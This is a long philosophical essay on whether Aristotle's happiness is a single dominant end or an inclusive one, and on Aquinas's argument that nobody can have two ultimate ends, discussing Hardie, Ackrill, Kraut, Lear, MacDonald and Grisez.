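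Even if we grant the single-end clause in full, the universal end could be either a single good or a whole made up of several. Following Wedin, Vranas observes that his reading is neutral between dominant and inclusive accounts of the best good. The *u* in the proof could be pleasure, with swimming, cake and Homer all serving it, or it could be a whole life in which the woman also wants the parts for themselves, including swimming, her father's happiness and understanding Homer. Aristotle calls this end happiness, and the proof works whether happiness is one activity or a life of many.

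## Aristotle's happiness: one activity or a life of many

Aristotle's term for the highest good, *eudaimonia*, is often translated as "happiness", but it does not mean a cheerful mood. In *Aristotle on Eudaimonia*, Ackrill suggested "the best possible life" as a closer equivalent. This translation explains why people can all want eudaimonia yet disagree about what it is.

It is hard to say which life Aristotle thought best. Most of the *Nicomachean Ethics* is about courage, justice, friendship and the like, which suggests that a happy life is full of such things. But near the end, Aristotle argues that perfect happiness is contemplation. In *Aristotle on Happiness, Virtue, and Wisdom*, Reece describes contemplation as active reflection on the first principles of reality by someone who already has a systematic grasp of them. It is more like a mathematician going over a proof she understands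 than searching for a new one. Both sides of the modern debate accept that Aristotle believed in a single highest end, but they disagree about whether it has parts.

### The conflicting passages

In *Nicomachean Ethics* I.7, Aristotle requires the highest good to be self-sufficient and *teleios*, a word that Brown (2022), in *Self-sufficiency in Aristotle*, glosses as "complete, final, end-like".

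Aristotle explains *teleios*, translated as "final" or "complete", by ranking ends. An end we choose for itself is more final than one we choose only for something else, and an end we never choose for something else is the most final of all. Honour, pleasure, understanding and the virtues rank below happiness because we choose them partly for the sake of happiness, but never choose happiness for the sake of them. The choice of translation already favours one side of the debate, since "complete" suggests a happiness with many parts, whereas an end can be final without having parts.

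For Aristotle, a self-sufficient good is one that on its own "makes life desirable and lacking in nothing". It has to be enough for someone who has parents, children, a wife, friends and fellow citizens, not only for someone who lives alone. He doesn't extend this list to friends of friends, because then it would have no end.

Later in the same chapter, Aristotle argues that plants feed and grow, and animals also perceive, but only humans reason, so the human good must lie in using reason well. He concludes that the human good is activity of the soul in accordance with virtue, and if there are several virtues, in accordance with "the best and most complete".

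In chapters 7 and 8 of Book X, Aristotle calls contemplation the highest, most continuous, most pleasant and most self-sufficient activity, and he says that other animals cannot be happy because they have no share in it. He says a life of courage, justice and the other practical virtues is happy only in a secondary way. Yet he hesitates even here, and Schofield (2006), in *Aristotle's Political Ethics*, draws attention to his remark that a life of nothing but reflection "would be above the human plan".

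Some scholars have given up on reconciling these passages. Reece lists several who find the account incoherent or undecided, and one, Jon Moline, who took the chapters on contemplation to be a joke at the expense of the philosopher Anaxagoras. Others think an editor joined two works that Aristotle never meant to combine. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Happy Lives and the Human Good*, ancient philosophers after Aristotle associated him with the view in the earlier books, that happiness requires moral virtue and some external goods. But Books I and X refer to each other several times, and Aristotle introduces the discussion in Book X as a return to the outline in Book I. Most interpreters have therefore tried to find one theory in both.

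### Dominant and inclusive ends

Hardie started the modern debate in 1965 by accusing Aristotle of conflating two questions about how people live: whether they plan their lives, and whether their plans give a dominating place to a single object, such as money, fame or science. Almost everybody plans a little, having noticed that pursuing one thing too keenly may mean losing something else they care about. Hardie adds that a person can even plan not to plan. But few people have a ruling passion, and Hardie could suggest only figures like Disraeli, with his political ambition, and Henry James, with his devotion to the novel.

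A *dominant end* is the single object that rules a life of the first kind. An *inclusive end* is the aim of a planner who has no ruling passion. John Rawls later adopted both terms. A woman might want to finish a novel, keep up her allotment and look after her father. These are her first-order ends. She might also want to fit them together so that the novel does not take up the time she owes her father. That further aim is a *second-order end*, because she could not state it without mentioning the others. Hardie describes happiness, on this view, as "the full and harmonious achievement of primary ends".

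Hardie thought that Aristotle should have said this and occasionally came close, for example when he says that the end of politics embraces the ends of the other arts. But Aristotle's considered answer was a dominant end, philosophy. Hardie traced the mistake to the *Eudemian Ethics*, Aristotle's other main work on the subject, which asks in which of our possessions the good life consists. Accepting the question in that form rules out the sensible reply, that the best life can't consist in getting one thing we want and losing all the rest. Hardie thought that was too great a loss "even for philosophy".

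The argument from human nature doesn't help Aristotle reach a dominant end either. Even if reason distinguishes us from other animals, people use it to run a household or a city as well as to do metaphysics. Hardie thought that human beings are set apart most by their ability to plan a life around an inclusive end, rather than by a talent for theory, which many people hardly have.

Hardie also argued that a dominant end cannot do without an inclusive one. The *Magna Moralia*, a treatise whose authorship scholars dispute, likens practical wisdom to a steward who arranges things so that his master has leisure for higher work. Hardie compares this role to that of a college bursar. But a city may have to order an astronomer out of his observatory to do his share of public business, because otherwise there may soon be no observatory. Even someone who lives for a single activity must sometimes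 set it aside to protect it. This is a fair point about planning, but it shows less than Hardie wanted. The astronomer who leaves his telescope so that he can return to it later still has one dominant end and is only being sensible about the means.

Hardie's better evidence comes from cases where people have to weigh one end against another. Aristotle's official view is that we deliberate only about means, yet he also discusses how much disgrace a person should accept for a worthwhile result. To answer that, people have to decide how much each thing matters, because finding the most efficient route to a fixed goal would not settle the question. In Hardie's view, to think this way is to set up an inclusive end.

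But his account also has a gap. A man who desires only gossip and cheap wine could satisfy those desires fully and harmoniously, yet Aristotle would not call him happy, because he thinks people can choose bad or inadequate ends. So an inclusive end that would satisfy Aristotle must fit together things that are worth wanting.

### Putting, golf and a good holiday

In a 1974 lecture to the British Academy, Ackrill offered a different version of the inclusive end. Judson (2009), in his memoir *John Lloyd Ackrill*, explains the problem it solved. Aristotle says that we seek other ends for the sake of happiness. If "for the sake of" always means "as a means to", happiness must be something separate from those ends, such as a state of mind they produce or one supreme activity they make possible.

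Ackrill replied that "for the sake of" can also express the relation of a part to a whole. A golfer putts for the sake of playing golf, and he may play golf for the sake of a good holiday. Putting and golf are "constituents of or ingredients in" these larger activities, not earlier steps that bring them about. In the same way, just acts, friendships and contemplation could all be for the sake of happiness because a happy life consists of them. Ackrill wrote that eudaimonia is "doing well", not the result of doing well.

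Ackrill held that the ingredients of happiness are parts of it, as putting is part of playing golf. MacDonald later called this relation subordination as a constituent. A golfer may not care for putting in itself, but Ackrill held that the ingredients of happiness are ends in themselves, and that happiness is the most final end "because it includes all final ends".

Belonging to a whole can give someone a further reason to choose a thing if the whole has some structure, but not if it is a mere list. If a woman already loves music and friendship, it seems to add nothing to say that she wants music for the sake of music-and-friendship. But a conductor may want the slow movement of a symphony both for its own beauty and for what it does between two fast ones. Similarly, a quiet evening may be worth more to a person in a busy week than in an empty one. Ackrill's answer therefore works best if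 a happy life is an arrangement, and he needs some account of how Aristotle thought the parts should be arranged.

Ackrill complains, in a sentence Reece quotes, that Aristotle "does not tell us how to combine or relate" good action and contemplation. He thought that Book I described a life with many valuable activities and that Book X was inconsistent with it.

### Can anything improve on happiness?

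The best evidence for the inclusive reading is a short argument at the end of Aristotle's discussion of self-sufficiency. He says that happiness is the most desirable thing of all "without being counted as one good thing among others". If we did count it that way, adding even the least of goods would make it more desirable, since a greater amount of good is always preferable to a smaller one. On the inclusive reading, the reasoning goes like this:

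1. If some good lies outside happiness, then happiness together with that good is more desirable than happiness alone.
2. Nothing is more desirable than happiness.
3. So no good lies outside happiness.

If happiness were contemplation alone, we could improve on it by adding another good, such as a good dinner, but we couldn't if it already included every good.

Kraut and others instead read the Greek to mean that happiness is the most desirable good when we compare goods one at a time, and that happiness with some other good added would be better still. Similarly, the best player in a football team is better than any other player, but we would rather have him and a goalkeeper than have him alone. On this reading, the passage allows happiness to be a single good, and line 2 of the argument is false.

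Aristotle has just called happiness "lacking in nothing", which would be odd if a dinner could improve it. This favours Hardie and Ackrill's side. But the phrase doesn't by itself commit anyone to an inclusive end, because a good might leave a life lacking in nothing without containing everything. Gabriel Richardson Lear (2004) argues that happiness makes a happy life good by being its "organizing principle". The steps that lead to a good end are worth taking because of that end, so happiness could make a whole life worth choosing while being only one part of it. Epicurus, whose highest good was tranquillity, also thought that the highest good leaves a life lacking in nothing. Smith (2026), in *The Rich Complexity of Eudaimonism*, lists this among the conditions that ancient theories of happiness shared, though they disagreed about what happiness was.

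The argument from addition also proves more than most defenders of the inclusive reading want. If happiness must include every good, then nobody has ever been happy, because everyone's life could have contained one more pleasant afternoon. A defender might say that happiness includes every *kind* of good, not every instance. But one more afternoon would still make it better, so line 1 applies again. She could instead say that happiness is the best combination of goods a human being can fit into a life, so that adding anything would push something out. This version seems the most reasonable, but it makes happiness impossible to improve because a life has limited room, and Aristotle doesn't mention that limit in his argument.

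Brown points out that Aristotle discusses the self-sufficiency of happiness twice in the *Ethics* and gives it a different meaning each time. Schofield explains that in Book X, contemplation is the most self-sufficient activity because it depends least on things outside itself. A person can't be generous without money and somebody to give it to, but she can think alone. This is a reason to rank contemplation above generosity, but not a reason to believe that a life of contemplation has everything in it.

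### The best and most complete virtue

Aristotle says that happiness is activity in accordance with "the best and most complete" virtue, and defenders of the inclusive reading have to explain why he seems to pick out just one. Ackrill took him to mean all the virtues together. He thought the argument from human nature could support no other conclusion, and he found the same view in the *Eudemian Ethics*, where Aristotle contrasts whole virtue with its parts and says that happiness is activity in accordance with complete virtue. Aristotle also speaks of "complete virtue" twice later in Book I of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, and Ackrill argued that he could not mean wisdom alone in those passages.

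Walker (2011), in *Aristotle on Activity "According to the Best and Most Final" Virtue*, reports that most commentators reject Ackrill's reading. "The best" of several virtues sounds like a single virtue. Book X opens its case for contemplation in almost the same words, and there the best virtue is plainly *sophia*, the theoretical wisdom we exercise in contemplating. Walker accepts that the best virtue is *sophia* but argues that happiness can still include many activities.

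His argument depends on the Greek preposition *kata*, "according to". On what he calls a restrictive reading, an activity accords with a virtue only if it is an exercise of that virtue. On a directive reading, an activity also accords with a virtue if the exercise of that virtue directs it. Aristotle uses the word in the directive way elsewhere. He says that a child should live according to his tutor's orders, which the child does by obeying the tutor, not by tutoring. He also describes the human function as activity according to reason "or not without reason", just after explaining that our desires can be rational by obeying reason, even though they involve no thinking. If he uses *kata* in the same way a few lines later, happiness consists of contemplation and whatever else we do under its direction.

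Walker uses an analogy from the *Eudemian Ethics* to explain how contemplation could direct a life, even though thinking about the stars doesn't tell anyone to pay a debt. Doctors give orders for the sake of health, so in one sense health rules medicine. In a well-run life, practical wisdom likewise guides action for the sake of contemplation.

Walker's opponents can reply that he has conceded their point. If we do everything else so that we can contemplate, contemplation looks like the highest end, and happiness is one activity after all. But a part of a whole can also be the end of the other parts. An accompanist plays for the sake of the singing, and both the playing and the singing are parts of the concert. Hardie had also allowed for this when he granted that an inclusive end may contain dominant ends.

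The harder question for Walker is how strongly contemplation directs other activities. If an act belongs to happiness only when it promotes contemplation, comforting a friend for an evening may not qualify. Walker says that contemplation can also direct other activities by limiting how far we pursue them. Comforting a friend then qualifies if it stays within those limits, but contemplation no longer explains why it was worth doing.

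### Kraut's hierarchy

Kraut's defence of a single highest activity allows the happy person to do many things, because happiness is different from a happy life. As Reece distinguishes them, *happiness* is an activity, and a *happy life* is a life that this activity makes happy. Such a life may be full of things that are not themselves happiness. According to Great Thinkers' *Aristotle on the Human Good*, which summarises Kraut's book of that name, Kraut thinks Aristotle identifies happiness with one type of good, the excellent activity of the rational soul, and orders all other goods beneath it. In the best life, contemplation is at the top, the practical virtues come below it and support it, and goods such as wealth and honour come lower still.

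The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's Ethics* gives an example of how the lower goods might fit in. Aristotle says that someone who is friendless, childless, weak and powerless will be less happy, because such a person has few opportunities for virtuous activity. Friends and money then seem to matter, at least for this purpose, as resources. On the inclusive reading, we might expect him to say instead that friends and children are parts of happiness.

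Aristotle also says in Book X that contemplation alone seems to be loved for its own sake, because nothing comes of it beyond the contemplating. Combined with Vranas's theorem, this remark gives an argument for Kraut's view. If we pursue everything for the sake of happiness, and we pursue contemplation for the sake of nothing else, then happiness and contemplation must be the same end. A defender of the inclusive reading can reasonably reply that the remark shows only that contemplation isn't a means to anything. It may still be part of something, as the last movement of a symphony is part of the symphony although no more music follows it.

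The most serious difficulty for Kraut's reading is that Aristotle says we must exercise the practical virtues for their own sake. Kraut can answer that justice is subordinate to contemplation as a means, in MacDonald's sense, since a just and orderly life also leaves time for thought. But Jennifer Whiting, whom Reece cites, objects that Aristotle also expects a virtuous person to act well reliably. Suppose a philosopher has promised to sit with a sick neighbour and then gets the chance to finish a line of thought instead. If he keeps his promises for the sake of contemplation, it isn't clear why he should keep this one. He could answer that contemplation needs a settled character, which people who make exceptions whenever it suits them don't have. That would explain why he should be the kind of person who keeps promises, but it seems a roundabout reason for sitting with his neighbour.

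### Lear's approximation

Lear tries to keep contemplation as the highest end without reducing the practical virtues to mere means to it. She proposes that we can pursue a lesser end for the sake of a higher one when the lesser *approximates* the higher, coming as close to it as circumstances allow. Aristotle uses a similar idea in his biology, where animals reproduce because they cannot live for ever and having offspring is as near as they can get. A brave or generous act resembles contemplation because it too uses reason excellently to grasp the truth, although that truth concerns what to do here and now. On this view, the philosopher who sits with his neighbour is doing something similar in value to contemplation, whether or not it gives him more time to think.

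The proposal handles Whiting's objection well because the act is worth doing even when it produces no contemplation. According to Reece, David Charles has a similar idea, but in his version contemplation is the clearest case of something fine, and other fine things, including virtuous acts, are related to it by analogy.

Approximation may be a further kind of subordination, because it doesn't match any of MacDonald's four. Suppose an amateur pianist tries to play a Schubert sonata as much like a great pianist as she can. Her playing doesn't help to bring about a great performance, so it isn't an instrument or a means, and it isn't part of one either. Nor is it a specification, because a specification of an end *attains* that end in a definite form, and she knows that she will fall short.

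However, it may not be a relation between an agent's ends. The pianist can calmly admit that the great performance won't happen. Under Anscombe's condition, she couldn't admit this if she were playing in order to make it happen. She is really trying to play *as well as she can*, and her playing this evening is a way of doing that. If we describe the brave man's end in the same way, as using his reason as excellently as his situation allows, then his brave act is a specification of that end. Contemplation would be another, better specification.

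Approximation makes more sense as an account of where value comes from. Contemplation could be an ultimate end in the older sense Richardson described, giving courage its value without being what the brave man aims at. Lear's proposal would then explain why courage is good, but not what he should do when he has to choose between courage and contemplation. If courage is good because it approximates contemplation, it is hard to see why he should ever prefer it when he could contemplate instead. Aristotle's remark that a human being lives among other people gives a reason, but that reason comes from other people's claims on him, not from courage's resemblance to contemplation.

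### Two kinds of happiness

Another group of interpreters, whom Reece calls relativists, tries to avoid the choice. They think Aristotle described two kinds of happiness for people in different circumstances. Those with the talent and leisure for philosophy can have perfect happiness, which is contemplation. Others can have a lesser happiness that consists in practical virtue.

This fits Aristotle's description of the practical life as happy in a secondary way. But he gives no sign in Book I that he is looking for two answers, and Reece points out that neither older camp has any reason to accept the compromise. Defenders of the inclusive reading think that even the best happiness includes practical virtue, which relativists deny. Aristotle also says that animals can't be happy because they don't contemplate, and Lear objects that this would be a poor explanation if there were another kind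 of happiness that didn't involve contemplation.

Reece thinks the debate has lasted because each side defends something Aristotle says. One side holds that happiness is virtuous activity with both practical and contemplative parts, and the other that it is contemplation, which has no practical parts. He argues that a satisfactory interpretation must accommodate both claims, though they seem incompatible, and that nobody has yet produced one.

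### Which goods, and how much of each

Whatever Aristotle meant, each reading describes a way a person could organise their ends, and each leaves a hard question for anyone who wants to live by it.

Defenders of an inclusive end have to say which goods belong to it and in what proportion, and they don't agree even about the first. Some count only virtuous activities as parts of happiness, while others also admit honour, money and good looks. Proportion is the harder question. The woman with the novel, the allotment and her father may accept that all three belong in her life and still not know what to do on Saturday. Sarah Broadie suggests that the happy person gives contemplation a special place by celebrating it, and J. O. Urmson suggests that the scholar's life is only the best *career*. Neither suggestion settles how she should divide her Saturdays. Hardie's appeal to harmony doesn't either,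 since several different arrangements might be harmonious. Perhaps no formula could settle it, and she needs the practical judgement that Aristotle describes in much of the *Ethics*. But then the inclusive end would result from her judgement more than it would guide it.

A dominant end gives an agent clearer guidance, since she can ask which choice best serves it. But anyone who defends a dominant end has to explain why anything else is worth choosing for itself. Kraut can say that other goods are valuable in themselves and also support the highest one, and Lear can say that they share its value to a lesser degree. Either answer allows a person to love her father for his own sake, so her other ends don't merely serve the dominant one. On both readings, Aristotle does not quite defend the monolithic conception, because he recognizes several other final ends below a single highest end, which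 is simple.

That position is consistent, but its highest end may not be ultimate in the sense of leaving nothing more to want. Suppose the woman's highest end is contemplation, and she gets as much of it as she wants. If she loves her father for his own sake and he is ill, she still wants something more.

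## Aquinas's argument that nobody can have two ultimate ends

In *Man's Ultimate End*, the question that opens the second part of his *Summa Theologiae*, Thomas Aquinas argues that people act for an ultimate end, that nobody can have two at the same time, and that each person wants everything else for the sake of the one she has. His case for a single end relies on the requirement that an ultimate end must leave nothing more to want. Aquinas thought he could prove that practical reasoning always aims in some way at the agent's final end, a view that medieval thinkers generally shared, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

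Each question in the *Summa* consists of several articles. In an article, Aquinas lists objections to a view, argues for the view, and then answers the objections. His answers matter as much as his arguments here, because they show what he was willing to count as one end.

Aquinas also limits his claim to properly human actions, which he defines as those that come from a deliberate act of will. The claim doesn't cover a man who strokes his beard while thinking hard about something else, because he isn't acting for an end that his reason has set.

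### Why a chain of ends must stop

In article 4, Aquinas argues that a series of ends can't go on for ever. He compares ends to things that move other things. In a train, each carriage pulls the one behind it only because the one in front is pulling it, so without an engine nothing would move, however many carriages there were. He thinks that lower ends similarly attract a person only because of a higher end, and that without an ultimate end she would desire nothing.

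He applies this to two orders. Suppose a man wants to visit his brother in Lisbon. The visit comes first in the *order of intention*, because it gives him his reason for everything else. It comes last in the *order of execution*, which starts with looking up trains. Aquinas says that both orders need a first member. Without the visit, the man would have no reason to look up trains, and without a first step, he would deliberate forever and never start.

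The argument applies only where each end depends on the next. Aquinas allows an infinite series whose members are connected incidentally. For example, someone can will something, will that he wills it, and so on without limit, but all these acts of will concern the same end.

The comparison with movement works less well if the lower ends have some appeal of their own, as each hill does for a walker who climbs it partly for the view. Even where it works, it shows only that each chain has a final end, not that there is an ultimate one. Aquinas calls both "ultimate ends", so he can seem to have proved more than he has. But he doesn't commit the fallacy Anscombe accused Aristotle of, because he gives separate arguments in article 5 that there is only one such end.

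### The argument from completeness

The best of these arguments starts from the idea that everything seeks its own perfection, meaning the full development of what it is. It goes like this:

1. What a person desires as her ultimate end, she desires as her perfect and complete good.
2. A complete good leaves nothing outside it for her to desire.
3. Suppose she had two separate ultimate ends, study and friendship. Each would have to be complete.
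4. If study were complete, she would have no desire left for friendship. But she does desire friendship, so study is not complete.
5. She therefore can't have both as ultimate ends.

Aquinas supports his conclusion with the biblical saying that nobody can serve two masters. He takes this to mean two masters who are not "ordered toward one another", since a servant could obey both a steward and the steward's employer.

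Someone might think that she would be completely satisfied either as a village doctor or with a life at sea, and that in either life she wouldn't miss the other. This isn't contradictory, so the argument shows only that she can't want *both* lives as complete goods at once. Aquinas could reasonably reply that, until she chooses, she has one end, which is to live in one of these two ways.

Step 1 is harder to defend. A woman can want study and friendship for their own sakes without regarding either as her perfect and complete good. The argument shows that she doesn't have two ultimate ends, but she may have none. A defender of mere plurality can therefore accept every later step. MacDonald saw that the appeal to a natural desire for perfection was a weakness, and he tried to do without it.

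### Natural desire and kinds of action

Aquinas's next argument compares willing with reasoning. Reasoning begins from what we know naturally, without proof, so willing must begin from what we desire naturally. Nature tends towards only one thing, he says, so there must be one natural object of desire, and that is the ultimate end.

The comparison seems to support the opposite conclusion, because reasoning starts from several principles, and Aquinas refers to them in the plural in article 4. Finnis points out that Aquinas also recognised several first principles of *practical* reasoning, each directing people towards a different basic good, and that he thought people naturally want all of these goods. Finnis accepts that human nature is a unity, but says it is a complex one, which we know only through its many capacities and the things they aim at. He argues that if the last end has the unity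 of human nature, it must also have the same complexity. On this view, Aquinas may be right that there is one natural end, but it would have many parts.

The remaining argument concerns how we classify actions. In article 3, Aquinas says that an action gets its moral kind from its end. Killing a man to uphold justice and killing him to satisfy one's anger may be physically alike, but they are morally different kinds. If particular ends determine the particular kinds, he reasons, then the general class of all voluntary actions must come from an end they share. He also holds that everything we can want belongs to one class, and that each class has one first principle.

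But things can belong to one class without having a common object. Crime novels, for example, belong to one genre but are about different crimes. Likewise, everything a person wants may fall under the description "something good". This would give her ends a common concept without giving her one thing to aim at. Aquinas himself draws this distinction in article 7.

### Several goods taken together

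One objection in article 5 draws on Augustine's report that some philosophers identified the ultimate end with four things: pleasure, tranquillity, the primary natural goods (such as health) and virtue. If these philosophers were right, the objection goes, a person could have four ultimate ends. MacDonald's example of an aggregate end has the same four parts.

Aquinas replies that those who placed their ultimate end in several goods "took them all together as the single complete good that is composed of them". So the argument from completeness rules out two separate goods that are each supposed to be everything a person wants, but it doesn't rule out one good with many parts.

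This also helps answer the objection that a man who has made pleasure his ultimate end must remain free to add riches. Aquinas answers that nobody's will can make opposites exist together. Given what Aquinas says about the four goods, the man can come to want riches as well as pleasure for their own sake, but not while still thinking that pleasure is all he needs. If he has an ultimate end, it has changed from pleasure to a life containing both.

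Wanting pleasure and riches "together" is not enough to make them a single end, however, because an aggregate end has to be more than a list. The man must want the combination as such. He might, for example, be willing to give up some pleasure because his life had become lopsided. Aquinas says that the complete good is *composed* of the four goods but doesn't explain in article 5 how they fit together.

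### Games and pure science

In article 6, Aquinas argues that a person wants *everything* for the sake of her ultimate end. One reason is that whatever she wants, she wants as good. If she doesn't want it as her complete good, she must want it as tending towards that good, since a beginning is always directed towards its completion. His other reason is again that lower ends can move a person only because the highest end does.

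The comparison with movement is harder to accept here than in article 4. If friendship is a final end, it can move someone by itself. A final end may also serve a further, higher end, but its attraction doesn't depend on doing so.

Aquinas considers two apparent exceptions, games played for no serious purpose and theoretical sciences pursued for the sake of knowing. He replies that a game has no end outside itself but is pleasant or restful, and so contributes to the good of the player, whose complete good is her ultimate end. He says that knowledge is likewise a good of the person who seeks it, and part of her complete good. He adds that a person need not always think about her ultimate end, just as a traveller need not think about his destination at every step.

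These replies are convincing if games and knowledge are constituents of a good life. A woman can spend Sunday afternoon on a chess problem without seeking any later benefit, and the afternoon can still be part of her living well. Grisez (2001), in *Natural Law, God, Religion, and Human Fulfillment*, agrees that the replies might work if the ultimate end consisted of many goods in a well-organised life. But he points out that Aquinas thought our true ultimate end was God alone, whom people attain through the *beatific vision*, a direct intellectual knowledge of what God is. It is much harder to see how working on a chess problem could be part of that vision.

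Aquinas says that having a body and having friends contribute to the well-being of perfect happiness, although neither is essential to it. Finnis takes this as an admission that the complete good consists of several goods in due order. Grisez considers it inconsistent, because a beatific vision that left nothing more to desire could not be improved by friends. Either way, Aquinas's argument for a single end leaves open whether that end is composite, and he needed further arguments to show that it is the beatific vision.

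### The concept and the thing

In article 7, Aquinas explains how people who live for different things can still share an ultimate end. He distinguishes the *concept* of an ultimate end from the *thing* in which someone seeks it. Everyone wants the concept to be realised, because everyone wants their own good to be complete. But people look for that complete good in different things, such as riches or pleasure, and so they live in different ways.

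He compares this to taste. Everyone enjoys sweetness, but some people like the sweetness of wine best and others that of honey. Aquinas thinks some preferences are better than others. The best sweet thing is the one that a person with the best taste enjoys most, and the most complete good is the one that a person with well-ordered affections wants as her ultimate end. A sinner still wants a complete good but seeks it in the wrong things.

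Modern authors call the concept a *formal* end and the thing a *concrete* end. "Whatever would satisfy me completely" describes a formal ultimate end. Being rich is a concrete ultimate end for someone who believes that riches would satisfy him completely. A concrete end can also have many parts, such as a life of music, friendship and public service for someone who thinks that such a life would leave her nothing more to want. A person can have the formal end without having settled on any concrete one.

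### MacDonald's four claims

The notes in *Macdonald, Scott* divide Aquinas's argument into four claims, A to D, and record how MacDonald weakened each to make it defensible. The table restates them in this report's terms.

| | Aquinas's claim | MacDonald's weaker version |
|---|---|---|
| A | Every human action is for the sake of some end. | Every action that results from deliberate willing is for the sake of some end. |
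| B | Every human action is for the sake of some ultimate end. | Every fully rational action is for the sake of at least one final end. |
| C | Each person does everything for the sake of one ultimate end. | A fully rational person does everything for the sake of one ultimate end. |
| D | Everyone does everything for the sake of the same ultimate end. | All fully rational people share a purely formal ultimate end. |

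With the change, A no longer covers beard-stroking or Anscombe's example of idly drumming one's fingers. MacDonald regards this weaker version as a truth about what deliberate action is. The change to B removes the ambiguity in article 4, since the regress argument now has to establish only a final end.

Claim C matters most for whether a person must have a single goal. MacDonald offers it as a standard of full rationality, not as a fact about everybody. He also replaces Aquinas's natural desire for perfection with rational people's ability to think about goodness in general as well as about particular good things. A woman who wants music, money and friends can therefore notice where they conflict and consider which of them belong in the best life she could lead. MacDonald thinks that someone who did this fully would arrive at one ultimate end, probably an aggregate, and that having more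 than one would make her incoherent.

People can plausibly do this, but it doesn't follow that they would be irrational if they didn't, or that they would end up with one arrangement if they did. The claim that reason requires several goals to form one plan needs a separate argument.

The weaker version of C also differs from what Aquinas wrote. *A single ultimate end only for "fully rational" agents* (2001) criticizes MacDonald's interpretation, and there is ample basis for criticism in Aquinas's text. In article 6, Aquinas says it is *necessary* that a man desires everything for the sake of his ultimate end, without limiting this to fully rational men. In article 5, one of his examples is the glutton, whose god is his belly. Aquinas certainly didn't think gluttons were fully rational, yet he took them to have one ultimate end. So MacDonald's version is better treated as a repair of the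 argument than as a report of what Aquinas meant. It is easier to believe than the original, but it no longer explains how most people's ends fit together.

### The politician and other counterexamples

Grisez, a Catholic moral theologian, thought it obvious that people can have two ultimate ends at once, because they do. Grisez gave four kinds of case:

- Joe is eleven and hopes to go to heaven. He also plays baseball just for fun, and he has never thought about how the two are related.
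- A politician cares in the end only about sexual pleasure and the power of high office. He knows his affairs put his career at risk, so he hides them.
- Susan is a devout Christian who falls in love with a man who isn't free to marry. She decides to live with him while holding on to her faith, and she hopes to repent one day.
- Faithful Christians sometimes deliberately commit *venial* sins, which are minor sins that, according to Aquinas, don't end a person's love of God.

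The politician is the most useful of these because his case needs no theology. When his secret comes out, he reluctantly gives up his affairs to stay in power. Grisez says that until then he plainly wanted both power and the affairs, each for its own sake. The sacrifice shows that he cared more about power, but it doesn't show that he had wanted the affairs for the sake of power, which, if anything, they threatened.

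MacDonald (2001), in *Aquinas's Ultimate Ends*, replied that such cases are irrelevant to Aquinas's argument. The politician has two *concrete* ends, but MacDonald reads Aquinas as writing about the formal end, which he describes as "something general and abstract", such as happiness or living well. The politician wants to live well and mistakenly thinks that living well consists of power and sex. MacDonald can attribute a single end to everyone, rational or not, because saying that someone wants to live well is a much weaker claim than saying that they have only one concrete end.

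This reading of article 5 is hard to sustain. Grisez (2008), in *The True Ultimate End of Human Beings*, observes that when Aquinas says a person can't want "two things" as her perfect good, he must mean two things in which she might look for it. Aquinas's examples are also of this kind. The glutton, for instance, seeks his complete good in the pleasures of eating, which is a definite aim, not an abstraction. The objection about pleasure, tranquillity, natural goods and virtue would also be irrelevant if Aquinas were discussing only the concept.

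In 2001 Grisez had offered another piece of evidence, which he omitted from this later list. Aquinas ends article 5 by saying that an individual has one ultimate end in the same way that the whole human race does. Grisez took this to show that Aquinas was discussing a particular person's definite end. But in article 7 Aquinas says that people agree only on the concept of an ultimate end and disagree about what that end is. If an individual's end is single in the same way, it may be single only as a concept, which would support MacDonald. Grisez was probably wise to omit this evidence, though the rest of his case is strong.

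Another critic, W. H. Marshner, tried to find a position between the two. He distinguished the package of goods a person wants as an ideal from the achievable arrangement, such as getting rich, through which he hopes to get them. He thought Aquinas allowed a person only one package at a time, and that Grisez had only found people with several arrangements. This describes some people sensibly, such as the politician, who might seek excitement and admiration through both office and sex. But Grisez shows that Marshner's distinction is between two sorts of thing a person can intend, whereas the one Aquinas drew in article 7 is between a concept and a thing.

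By 2008, however, Grisez's critics had persuaded him that Aquinas could answer three of his four cases with the reply about goods taken together. Joe's ultimate end could be a set that includes both God and baseball, the politician's could be power together with pleasure, and Susan's could be God together with her relationship.

Grisez may have conceded too much. As Grisez describes him, Joe has never thought about heaven and baseball together, so to say that Joe takes the *set* as his end is to credit him with a further goal he has never formed. If Joe breaks his wrist and can't play, he loses baseball, but he needn't feel that a larger whole has lost a part. He is better described as having a mere plurality of ends, at least until he is old enough to wonder how the two fit together. The politician is different because he has to keep managing the conflict between his ends. But he can do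 that without wanting the combination, and he might be happier if one of the desires went away.

Grisez kept only the case of venial sin, which he developed with the example of Miriam, who has long tried to live for God's kingdom. Her sister has confided in her about a botched abortion. When their mother asks what is wrong, Miriam lies to protect her relationship with her sister, even though she thinks God won't be pleased. She can't be lying for God's sake, so Grisez concludes that this relationship is a second ultimate end for her. Aquinas can't reply that her end is a set containing both, because he holds that venial sinners keep their true ultimate end, which is God alone.

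This is a serious difficulty for Aquinas's theology but a smaller one for the general thesis. Someone without his view of sin could say that Miriam wants a life that includes both God and her sister, and that she has put her sister first. MacDonald could say that she isn't fully rational when she lies, which Miriam might well accept. So the example counts against Aquinas's version of claim C but not against MacDonald's.

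### Is a purely formal end empty?

If the single end is only formal, described as "whatever satisfies me completely", it may also fail to guide any choice. Suppose the politician has to decide whether to spend the evening with a donor or with his mistress. Telling him to choose whatever belongs to a completely satisfying life doesn't help, because he wants to know which evening that is. Whichever he chooses, we could say afterwards that he did it for the sake of living well, so that end can't explain why he chose one evening over the other.

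It is also unclear whether he would be aiming at a further end. If his complete satisfaction just means getting everything he wants, then wanting it adds nothing to wanting power and sex. A defender of mere plurality could agree that everyone has a formal ultimate end in this sense.

Anscombe's condition, that nobody can act for the sake of something while admitting it won't happen, adds to the difficulty for Aquinas's argument. The politician could be a cynic who says, "None of this will ever satisfy me completely," and goes on campaigning. If so, he isn't campaigning for the sake of complete satisfaction, although he may still be campaigning for power.

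The formal end still has some use, however. Finnis asks whether a life in which one had a certain good would be fully satisfactory. The politician can ask this about office, affairs or both together, and he may notice that he would have nobody to talk to. Finnis says that asking this question is a way both to criticise each basic good, by showing that it isn't enough by itself, and to support it, by giving us a further reason to want it as part of whatever *would* be enough. Someone who asks the question honestly has a reason to look for what is missing from her life and to distrust anyone who tells her that money is all she needs.

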